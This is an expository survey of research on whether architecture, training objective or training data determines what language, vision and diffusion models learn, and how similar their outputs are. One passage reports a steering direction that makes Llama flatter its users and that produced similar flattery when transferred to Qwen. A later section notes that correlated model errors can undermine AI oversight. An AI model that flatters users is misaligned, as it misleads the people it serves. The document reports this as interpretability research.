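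Hybrid models allow another comparison, because their attention layers and recurrent layers sit in one network and so learn from the same data. The two kinds of layer mostly specialize, which suggests that architecture affects what they learn. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let two hybrids read a text and then kept only one of the two memories. With only attention's memory, the models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact facts, and with only the recurrent state they retained none. The language of the answer was preserved 70–80% of the time with only the recurrent state and 1% of the time with only attention's memory. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also finds that in one of these models, Qwen3.5, attention matters more for retrieval and the recurrent layers matter more for ordinary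 text prediction.

The split may not be absolute. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) claimed that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval in two other hybrid families. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) then altered a fact in the recurrent memory after a hybrid's last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the model answering with the altered fact by between 1.3 and 2.7. The other three showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training clearly explained the difference.

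### Features that look alike but work differently

In the most tightly controlled comparison, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Convergent Evolution*) trained networks with different architectures, each with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In every architecture, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 had components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. By this measure, all the networks had learned the same feature.

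The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85, and two modern recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 78 and 77. An LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s, scored near 0, even though its signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Numbers ending in 3 may differ on average from numbers ending in 4, which is enough to create the periodic signal, but no linear classifier can separate the groups if the numbers within each one vary much more than the groups differ. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same periodic signal.

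Architecture therefore made a large difference for the LSTM but only a modest one among the three successful designs. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, was enough to make the LSTM learn the usable form too. The optimizer mattered about as much as the choice among the three successful designs. With a different optimizer, the transformer fell from 85 to 72 while Mamba-2 rose to 80. Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the optimizer or choosing a different one of those three designs. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from another passage, the transformer's score fell to 29, although the periodic signal remained. The models therefore needed the right kind of text to learn the usable feature, but not every architecture learned it from that text.

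### When the text differs as well

Comparisons of widely used models are harder to interpret, because those models rarely share training data. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code-writing transformers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which learned from different data. He worked with neurons rather than autoencoder features, which have no built-in counterparts in another model. For each of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as a loop or an import, he wrote many prompts containing the construct and recorded the neurons that were active in all of them. He then removed the neurons that also responded to the bare keyword, for example inside a comment. The share that remained measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the construct.

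The constructs with more of this circuitry were largely the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the circuitry was in different layers. In both languages, construct-specific processing peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For six simple Python constructs, such as "break" and "pass", Qwen's circuits were already large at layers 2 to 3, while DeepSeek's stayed nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily.

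Both models are transformers, so attention versus recurrence cannot explain this gap. Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures but were trained on the same corpus, had their features in much the same order. The two results together do not show that data is the cause. Wilam notes that his two models differ in their whole training runs and that his design cannot isolate one cause. His methods also differ too much from the Fudan team's for a direct comparison.

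In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024), Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues measured how much grammatical properties such as tense or clause type shape each model's representations of sentences. The expanded version covers 43 models. Release date best predicted which models were alike, followed by model family. Whether a model was a transformer, a state-space model or a recurrent network added little. For example, a middle layer of a Pythia model was closest to a layer of Mamba and farthest from a layer of Qwen3, even though Pythia and Qwen3 are both transformers. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, which fits the idea that data matters more than architecture. But they are also close in age, and the researchers had no good measure of what each model was trained on, so release date may be a proxy for the data or for many other changes in how developers build models.

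A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models, so researchers can use it to look for features the models don't share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that ordinary crosscoders favor shared features, because training rewards each feature for helping to reconstruct both models' activations. In their version, they reserve part of the dictionary for each model. This makes unshared features easier to find, but it can't show how common they are, since the researchers decide how much to reserve.

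Using the shared part, they translated a direction that makes Meta's Llama model flatter its users into Alibaba's Qwen, where it produced similar flattery. The features specific to one model included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for claims of American superiority, and one in an open OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Changing the strength of these features changed how the models answered. All of these models are transformers, so the differences more likely come from their training data and post-training than from their basic design, although the comparison does not separate these causes.

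## In vision models, what matters more: architecture, objective or training images?

Researchers can compare vision models more systematically than language models. Vision models are cheaper to train, and hundreds have been published, many in sets that share a dataset but differ in architecture, or share an architecture but differ in objective. Their objectives also vary much more. Supervised models learn to predict the labels people gave to photos. Self-supervised models need no labels and learn, for example, that two crops of one photo belong together. Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn which caption goes with which photo. By comparing models that differ in only one respect, researchers can approximate an experiment without training anything.

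Comparisons of public vision models are observational, because nobody assigned the training recipes at random. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, collected 64 such models and found that objective and training data largely went together. None of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos with versions of about 1,000 and 21,000 categories, and only image-text models had trained on the largest web collections. So if image-text models turn out alike, the reason could be the captions or the web photos.

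Public models are also the ones that worked well enough to release. Designs that learn badly from the same photos are mostly missing, so these comparisons probably understate how much architecture can matter. The groups compared are often small, and a comparison of nine models can easily miss a large effect.

### Shared dimensions in 162 models

The broadest of these comparisons is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 162 models on the same 22,248 photos, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. From each model they took the second-to-last layer's vectors z and computed how similar every two photos were:

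S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for two photos with identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the vectors move apart, with σ setting how fast it falls. They then looked for a table W with one row per photo, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension. One column might have high values for animals and another for outdoor scenes. If a dog photo has 0.9 and 0.1 in those two columns and a horse photo has 0.8 and 0.5, their similarity is 0.9×0.8 + 0.1×0.5 = 0.77.

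Each dimension is a list of numbers for the same photos, so the researchers could compare dimensions directly across models. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one to maximize total agreement, measured by the squared cosine between the matched lists. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance using shuffled photos.

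The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Independent runs of the same model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the practical maximum. The 0.84 probably comes from repeating the decomposition on one trained network, since most public models exist in a single trained copy. In that case, nobody knows how much of the shortfall a new training seed alone would produce.

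The shared dimensions mostly corresponded to kinds of objects. For 1,059 of the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues asked people what the photos with the highest values had in common. Raters could not name a pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photos by meaning or by both meaning and appearance. Untrained networks scored near zero.

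The peculiar dimensions matter about as much to a model as the shared ones. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time, the rest reproduced the similarity table worse by about the same amount whether the missing dimension was peculiar or shared. Universality was also unrelated to a model's size or its ImageNet accuracy, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that stronger models converge, a trend that Huh and colleagues reported for 78 vision models.

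### Changing one factor at a time

To compare recipes, the researchers averaged each model's 50 scores and looked at groups of models that differ in roughly one factor. For comparisons of several groups they report omega squared, an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the grouping accounts for. With k groups and N models,

ω² = (k−1)(F−1) / ((k−1)(F−1) + N)

where F is the variation between the groups' averages relative to the variation inside the groups. F is about 1 if the grouping makes no difference. For two groups they report Hedges' g, which is the gap between the averages in standard deviations.

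| What differs | What stays fixed | Models | Result for universality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | ImageNet classification, 1,000 categories | 64 | ω² = 0.07, not significant |
| Task, from removing noise to naming objects | ResNet-50, one set of images | 23 | ω² = 0.60, p < 0.001 |
| Self-supervised method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | g = 1.76, p = 0.065 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | Vision transformer, 15 million captioned photos | 9 | ω² = 0.38, not significant |
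| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 categories | Matched architectures | 12 | g = −0.18, not significant |
| Web collection | Large vision transformer, CLIP objective | 7 | Less spread than in seven random models |
| Faces or varied objects as training images | Architecture and objective | 4 | 0.056 for faces, 0.102–0.106 for objects |

The architecture comparison covers 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and three hybrids. F was 2.54, which gives an effect size of 0.07. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so a moderate effect is still possible. The reported p-value of 0.33 is corrected for multiple tests, and would be about 0.07 without the correction.

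A bigger problem with concluding that architecture doesn't matter is that the test measures whether one architecture's models are more universal than another's, not whether a convolutional network resembles a transformer. Suppose 81 of the 162 models were identical convolutional networks, the other 81 were identical transformers, and the two groups had nothing in common. Every model would match 80 of the other 161 perfectly and score about 0.5. The averages would be equal and ω² would be near zero, even though architecture completely determined which models matched. The real models are surely nowhere near this, and leaving out entire model families barely changed the ranking of scores. But the same reservation applies to every row of the table.

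The comparison of tasks uses Taskonomy, a set of ResNet-50s (standard 50-layer convolutional networks) trained on the same photos of indoor scenes, each for a different task. With the images and architecture fixed, the objective made a large difference (F = 12.7, ω² = 0.60). Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks about three-dimensional structure, and then those trained on two-dimensional image tasks such as removing noise.

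All the Taskonomy models scored low, though, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12 against a median of 0.22. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the training tasks, but the narrowness of the images would explain it equally well. The design can't separate the two explanations because these models were all trained on the same images.

The other two rows about objectives show no statistically significant effect, but I would not treat that as strong evidence that objectives don't matter. Among self-supervised ResNet-50s, methods that learn to tell photos apart scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than methods that solve puzzles, such as guessing how far a picture has been rotated. The estimated effect of learning from images, captions or both was 0.38, more than five times the estimate for architecture, but with only nine models it could not reach significance.

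### How different were the training images?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither the scale nor the choice of training dataset substantially changed universality. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other factors, because most of the datasets they compared are fairly similar. Both versions of ImageNet consist of labeled photos, mostly of single things, and the seven web collections are all huge, varied sets of captioned photos.

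The test on those seven models is also easy to pass. It compared the spread in their scores with the spread among seven models drawn at random from all 162. Random models differ in architecture, objective and data at once, so their scores would be expected to vary more even if the choice of web collection had a fair-sized effect. The test does show that swapping one big web collection for another changes scores less than changing all three at once.

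The four models in the last row of the table differ much more in their training images. They use IPCL, a self-supervised method from *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, which trained networks on different image collections to test how their "visual diet" affects their match to the brain. The model trained only on faces scored 0.056, and the ones trained on varied objects scored nearly twice as much. That gap of about 0.05 is somewhat smaller than the 0.07 between the best and worst groups of Taskonomy tasks. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that training data has an effect when the images differ substantially.

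Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. They suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself, which every model has to represent. This seems right for the collection as a whole, but the objective had a large, clear effect in the one comparison that held the images and the architecture fixed and had a reasonable number of models. Later training can shift the score too. Eight of nine models became more universal after extra training to match human judgments of which photos are alike.

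### Architecture and task next to a change of seed

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) used a different method and included the baseline that the larger study lacks. They split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary. They then used regularized linear regression to predict each component's values on 872 photos from another network's activations. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across all the other networks in the set.

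They did this for several sets of networks:

- 20 copies of a small ResNet that differ only in their initial weights
- 19 different architectures, including transformers and MLP-Mixers, that all learned ImageNet classification
- 9 ResNet-50s that learned different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles
- 20 untrained networks

In all three trained sets, most components scored close to 0, meaning that other networks had nothing like them, and a small group scored close to 1. The pattern was much the same whether the networks differed in architecture, in task or only in their initial weights.

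This result may be compatible with the large effect of the task in the Taskonomy models. Chen and Bonner compared the overall shape of the results and did not estimate how much each factor contributes, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the sets. Their nine tasks also include several self-supervised methods designed to produce generally useful features, whereas Taskonomy includes narrow tasks such as finding edges.

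The claim that most dimensions are peculiar to one network also needs some care, because Chen and Bonner counted every component equally, including those along which the activations barely vary. Universal components tend to have high variance, so two networks could share most of what varies in their activations and still have thousands of tiny components that don't match. This may be why Chen and Bonner disagree with Mahner and colleagues about how much the shared part matters. Mahner and colleagues compressed each model into 50 dimensions, which leaves little room for tiny ones, and found that the peculiar dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones.

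All the networks in the main comparisons were trained on similar images. In an analysis they call preliminary, Chen and Bonner also looked at public networks that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different kinds of images: single objects, busy scenes, faces or places. These networks still shared a subset of dimensions. This is consistent with the IPCL result, since a model can share some dimensions with the others but fewer than the others share among themselves.

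### Does similarity carry over from one set of images to another?

Two models might represent flowers similarly but satellite pictures differently. To test for this, Ciernik and colleagues used linear CKA to measure the similarity between all 2,016 pairs of their 64 models on each of 23 image datasets. They then correlated the lists of similarities for two datasets at a time. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are more alike on flowers also tend to be more alike on satellite pictures. They call this consistency.

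The correlation averaged 0.76 across all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking of model pairs by similarity therefore carries over fairly well from one dataset to another, but the similarity scores themselves don't. For example, supervised models looked much alike on photos of pets but not on ImageNet. Convergence measured on one test set may therefore not hold on another.

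The training objective had the largest effect on how consistently similarities between models carried over from one image dataset to another. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those between supervised and image-text models worst. Architecture and model size made less difference. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions push a model toward particular categories, so that its features mainly suit photos of those categories.

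They also plotted the models on a map that places similar ones close together, which avoids the problem with the two camps. Image-text models clustered together, and so did most self-supervised ones, but the researchers saw no obvious clusters by architecture or size. Image-text models were also the most alike by similarity score.

The overlap between objective and training data weakens this finding, as the researchers acknowledge. In a follow-up, they compared six models, one ResNet-50 and one large vision transformer for each of the three objectives, and found the same pattern. This controls for architecture and size but not for data, since the image-text ResNet-50 was trained on 400 million web images and the self-supervised one on ImageNet.

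To isolate the effect of training data, Ciernik and colleagues compared two versions of four convolutional architectures, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. Both versions were trained to classify images. Similarities among the Places365 models carried over better from one test dataset to another. Perhaps a narrow dataset leaves fewer ways of solving the task, whereas ImageNet's variety lets models rely on different cues. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the kind of training image matters, although their main analysis, which mostly compared training datasets by size, found little effect. Four models give only six pairs, so each correlation is rough.

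Consistency is also different from similarity. A group of models can be quite unlike each other and still score high on consistency if they differ in the same way on every dataset. Self-supervised models, for example, were less similar to each other than image-text models were, but more consistent.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found more of a role for architecture. It merged several similarity measures into one and grouped vision models by the result. The groups followed both architecture and type of supervision, but all the self-supervised models, including convolutional networks and transformers, fell into one group. Single measures separated the groups less clearly, so a study that uses only one could miss the effect of architecture.

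### Matching brains is a different outcome

Much of the research on these factors comes from neuroscience, where the goal is to find which networks best predict brain activity. We can't infer from these results how closely the networks match each other, because two networks might predict a brain area equally well by capturing different parts of its activity.

Networks can also share features that have little to do with human vision. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count red pixels, which would all share that feature. They found a real case in their untrained networks, which all had some components in common. These components match because photos have regular statistics that survive even random filters. Human brain scans predicted them much less well than they predicted the shared components of trained networks.

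*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. For real objects, the networks captured the early stages of visual processing well but not the later stages. For artificial objects, they captured neither. These results hardly varied with architecture or training, so the networks had similar gaps.

The two outcomes go together in trained networks. Among the 162 models, those with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects (a correlation of 0.74). In Chen and Bonner's data, reducing a network to its 10 or even 5 most universal components did not lower its similarity to the human visual cortex. They also found almost no components shared with the brain that appeared only in networks with particular architectures or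 tasks. This supports their view that architecture and task play a minor role in what networks have in common with brains, though the rest of each network can still depend on how it was built and trained.

Later papers also cite the large study by Conwell and colleagues (2024, in *Nature Communications*), which supplied most of the 162 models, for both outcomes. Mahner and colleagues cite it among work showing that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for matching brains and behavior. Ciernik and colleagues cite it for the similarity between models, and report that training data was a key factor, possibly more important than architecture, objective and the choice of similarity measure. Both accounts suggest that data matters more than architecture, but only Ciernik and colleagues suggest that it may also matter more than the objective, and they are describing similarity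 between models.

### Ranking the factors

I would rank the objective first, training images second and architecture last in their effect on similarity between models, though I am much less certain about the order of the first two than about architecture coming last. The objective had the largest effect in the best-controlled comparison and sorted models most clearly on the map. Its lead may partly reflect which models exist. Public vision models have objectives ranging from removing noise to matching images with captions, but most learned from broad collections of everyday photos, so the objective had more opportunity to make a difference. Training images might well come first in a collection with more models trained only on faces, medical scans or satellite pictures.

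The ranking also depends, as Betker's claim does, on how broadly one defines data. Two Taskonomy models see the same images but learn from different target answers. If those answers count as data, the large effect of the task is an effect of data. This question mostly doesn't arise in language model pretraining, because the target answers come from the text itself and almost everyone uses the same objective. Since the objective ranks first in vision, keeping it nearly constant leaves more of the differences between language models for data to explain.

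Architecture ranks last, which agrees with the small gap between Pythia and Mamba, but this result comes from popular designs that train well. The studies also disagree most directly about architecture's rank. Chen and Bonner saw no clear difference between the effects of changing the architecture and changing the task, and the study that merged several measures found that architecture still helps determine which models group together.

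## Do models trained on the same data behave alike?

Betker's post was about what models produce, and similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs. Researchers have compared outputs directly in small language models trained on the same text, image generators trained on the same pictures, and deployed language models whose developers mostly don't disclose their training data. The deployed models matter most in practice, but agreement between them is the hardest to interpret.

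### Identical text in an identical order

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small language models, called the Parc models (short for "parallel architecture"), on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. There were six transformers with the Pythia design, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Each had between 130 and 169 million weights, and all used the same tokenizer. Each architecture was trained with the same six seeds, so the three models that shared a seed read the same passages at the same step of training.

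To compare them, the team took about 78,000 sentences that were not in the training text and picked one word in each. They recorded the log probability that each model gave this word, given the words before it. From step 80 onward, the correlation between any two models' log probabilities was at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed, architecture or both. By step 80, a model had read about 42 million tokens, or 2% of its training text.

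Agreement that early suggests that the models were learning something simple. The researchers tried to predict the log probabilities from three measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to the meaning of the preceding words. If "at the end of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection and "the" comes next 600 times, the 5-gram probability of "the" is 0.6. They combined the measures in a linear regression:

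log p(word) ≈ a · log(frequency) + b · log(5-gram probability) + c · (similarity to context) + d

When it fit best during training, this regression explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. All the models went through the same phases. At first their predictions followed word frequency more and more closely, then frequency lost weight while the 5-gram probability gained it, and finally both leveled off. The fit was best while frequency mattered most and got worse afterward, but the three measures explained at least half of the variance in all but the very earliest steps.

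The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Much of it probably comes from any trained model giving "the" a higher probability than "thimble". An average over ordinary words also can't show whether two models are equally good at arithmetic or make up the same false facts. Even a correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance in one model's predictions unexplained by the other's. The Parc models were also trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than Olmo Hybrid.

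The team found the same phases in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, which trained on the Pile instead of OpenWebText. Swapping the word counts of the two collections barely changed the fit. Michaelov and colleagues therefore suggest that the task of predicting the next word is the largest factor, and perhaps the decisive one. This supports Betker on architecture but not on the dataset, since any large collection of English would probably produce the same phases. The largest Pythia models moved furthest from the simple word counts late in training, when they had begun to beat the smaller ones on benchmarks, so the evidence that architectures agree is strongest for what models learn before the skills people care about.

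### Identical noise, nearly identical pictures

Image generators, Betker's own example, allow a more precise test. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise, using a procedure called the sampler. If the sampler adds no randomness, the starting noise determines the final picture. Researchers can therefore give two models the same noise and compare the resulting pictures pair by pair.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, did this in a study whose first version appeared in October 2023, four months after Betker's post. Their reproducibility score is

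RP = P( sim(x₁, x₂) > 0.6 )

where x₁ and x₂ are the two models' pictures from the same noise. The similarity comes from a network designed to detect copied images, and 1 is a perfect match. According to earlier research, pictures above 0.4 already look very much alike. The team estimated each score from 10,000 noise samples.

They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photos in ten categories. Six were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, and one was a transformer. The models also differed in training loss, sampler, and the way training added noise. The lowest score for any pair was 0.7, so even the least similar pair drew closely matching pictures from 70% of the noise samples. This is good evidence for Betker's claim that convolutional networks and transformers produce the same images. In a wider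 comparison of 20 models, every pair scored above 0.6, but pairs with similar architectures scored higher, as did pairs trained to imitate the same teacher model.

His other claim, that autoregressive and diffusion models produce the same images, is harder to test this way because an autoregressive model has no starting noise to share. Zhang and colleagues tested two other kinds of generator that turn random numbers into pictures. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to compress pictures into short codes and rebuild them. Two GANs or two VAEs given the same random numbers did not produce matching pictures.

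Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs and VAEs had not captured the distribution of the data, but that doesn't follow. Nothing in a GAN's training ties a particular random input to a particular picture, so two GANs could generate the same range of pictures but assign them to different inputs. A diffusion model doesn't have this freedom, because the distribution of the data and the way training adds noise determine the ideal direction of every denoising step. The reproducibility score is therefore a stricter test than whether two models generate the same kinds of picture, and a low score is weak evidence that a GAN failed to learn the distribution.

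### When the training images determine everything

Agreement between models can reflect memorization or generalization, depending on the amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models of several sizes on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10. They scored generalization as the share of generated pictures that don't closely match any training image. With few images relative to the size of the network, the models agreed with each other but were all copying the training set, which the researchers call the memorization regime. With more images, the agreement broke down. With more still, the models agreed again and produced new pictures, which the researchers call the generalization regime.

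For the memorization regime, the ideal solution can be written down. Leaving out a scaling factor, a noisy image is x = y + σε, where y is a training image, ε is random noise and σ is the noise level. The network receives x and has to guess y, and training penalizes the squared error. The best guess under squared error is the average of all possible answers, weighted by how probable each one is given x. A training set of N images allows only N answers, y₁ to y_N, so the best guess is

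ŷ(x, σ) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The formula contains the training images and the noise level and nothing about the network.

Suppose two one-pixel training images have brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel is 4. At a noise level of 5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.49, and the best guess is about 4. At a noise level of 1, the first image's weight is about 22,000 times the second's, and the best guess is almost exactly 0. As the noise falls, the guess approaches the nearest training image, so the sampler ends on a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues found that trained networks closely matched this formula as long as the training set was small.

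This comes close to proving Betker's claim. Under his condition of enough weights and training time, the dataset and the choice of how to add noise determine the model. But a model that fully meets this condition can only reproduce its training images. A diffusion model is useful because it falls short of the ideal solution, so what it generates must depend partly on something other than the training set.

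### What fills the gap

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two U-Nets of the same design on non-overlapping sets of face photos, then had both generate images from the same noise. With 1 to 100 photos per set, each network copied its own training photos. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training photos. With 100,000, they generated nearly identical new faces that resembled no photo in either set.

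What the networks learned therefore no longer depended on the individual photos, only on the distribution they came from. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 photos should be far too few. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the networks have strong inductive biases, which means their architecture and training method favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and that these biases happen to suit photographs.

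When given a noisy image, the networks kept some patterns in it and shrank others. These patterns are wave-like, following the contours of objects and filling the smooth regions between them. The networks used such patterns even on artificial images for which other patterns would work better, so the preference comes partly from the networks themselves.

However, both networks had the same design and presumably the same biases, so the experiment can't show whether a network with different biases would fill the gap in the same way. The match between U-Nets and a transformer on CIFAR-10 suggests that it often would. Zhang and colleagues think the models match because they all approach the true distribution of the data. They tested this on artificial data with a known distribution, and their diffusion model's error shrank as they gave it more examples. They also trained a new model only on 50,000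 pictures generated by an earlier one with the same architecture, and the two reached a reproducibility score of 0.80.

Later work has not settled how much the architecture contributes. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer selects one of them. The paper cites research that attributes diffusion models' ability to generate new images to the way convolutional networks process small neighborhoods and apply the same filters across the image. But its own experiments use only U-Nets, on the ground that comparing architectures in a controlled way is delicate.

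### Where image models stop agreeing

Models that agree on ordinary generation can still disagree on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. U-Nets still matched U-Nets and transformers matched transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped sharply, to below 0.3 for one of the test pictures. The researchers suggest this may be because their inpainting method uses the denoiser's gradient (how its output changes when its input changes) as well as its output, or because it feeds the network images unlike those in training. Either way, the networks had learned functions that agree on familiar inputs but differ elsewhere.

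Agreement was also much weaker in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Versions 1-3 and 1-4 both continued training from the weights of version 1-2 and used the same subset of LAION-5B, a web collection of captioned images. Versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 used different subsets. With one prompt, 1,000 noise samples and the easier threshold of 0.4, versions 1-3 and 1-4 matched on 63% of the samples, while pairs among versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 matched on fewer than 21%. Version 1-3 was therefore much more like the model that shared its data than the model whose weights it started from, which suggests that data mattered more than starting weights. This was a single prompt, though, and even versions 1-3 and 1-4 failed to match on 37% of the samples. Some of those pictures were mirror images of each other, and the researchers suspect that random changes to the training images caused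 this.

Starting weights mattered more when new data was scarce. The team trained one model on a related photo collection and then adjusted only its attention layers on a few CIFAR-10 images. This model differed from one trained from scratch on the same few images and copied them less. With many images, the earlier training made little difference.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

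People outside the companies usually can't check how much training data two deployed language models share, so researchers can only measure how alike the answers are and look for patterns. Two accurate models agree on most exam questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

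Their largest dataset, from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, covered 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Some pairs agreed far more often, such as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

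Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 0.066 to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture added 0.076. The architecture effect may not be evidence against Betker, because an architecture label on Hugging Face often identifies a family of models, such as Llama, and many members of a family probably started from the same pretrained weights. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. When two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate is about 0.135 higher than that of two average models, while a shared developer adds only 0.022.

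Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree. With four options and two models that are each right half the time, c_exp is 0.5×0.5 + 0.5×0.5×1/3, or 0.33. If the models agree 60% of the time, κ is 0.27/0.67, or about 0.4. A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than chance.

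The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so that similarities between one company's models would not inflate the result. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both this team and Kim and colleagues took models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results are not independent. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before.

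Both measures assume that a model that misses a question is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers, but exam writers include wrong answers that look right. Suppose that on every four-option question one wrong answer attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two split the rest. Two models with nothing else in common would then pick the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both missed, almost exactly the rate on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract better models in particular. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, because strong models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explain the trend and found only slightly more similarity on them, but a hard question doesn't necessarily have one tempting wrong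 answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions. The differences between each model's ratings and a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of that correlation comes from comparing every model to the same human ratings. If the human misjudged a resume, that error affects both models' differences, even if the models have nothing in common.

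In one simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those resumes may have been a poor fit, in which case the models' agreement was justified.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

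Models can give the same answer to an exam question because it has a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used open-ended requests, such as for a slogan or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these prompts to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They converted the answers to vectors with an OpenAI model and measured the similarity between them. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from the same model were even more alike, with an average similarity per prompt above 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

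Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a reference point for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a fairer baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The lower end of the range between models, 0.71, is therefore about what different ideas on the same topic would produce. Some excess similarity remains, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs.

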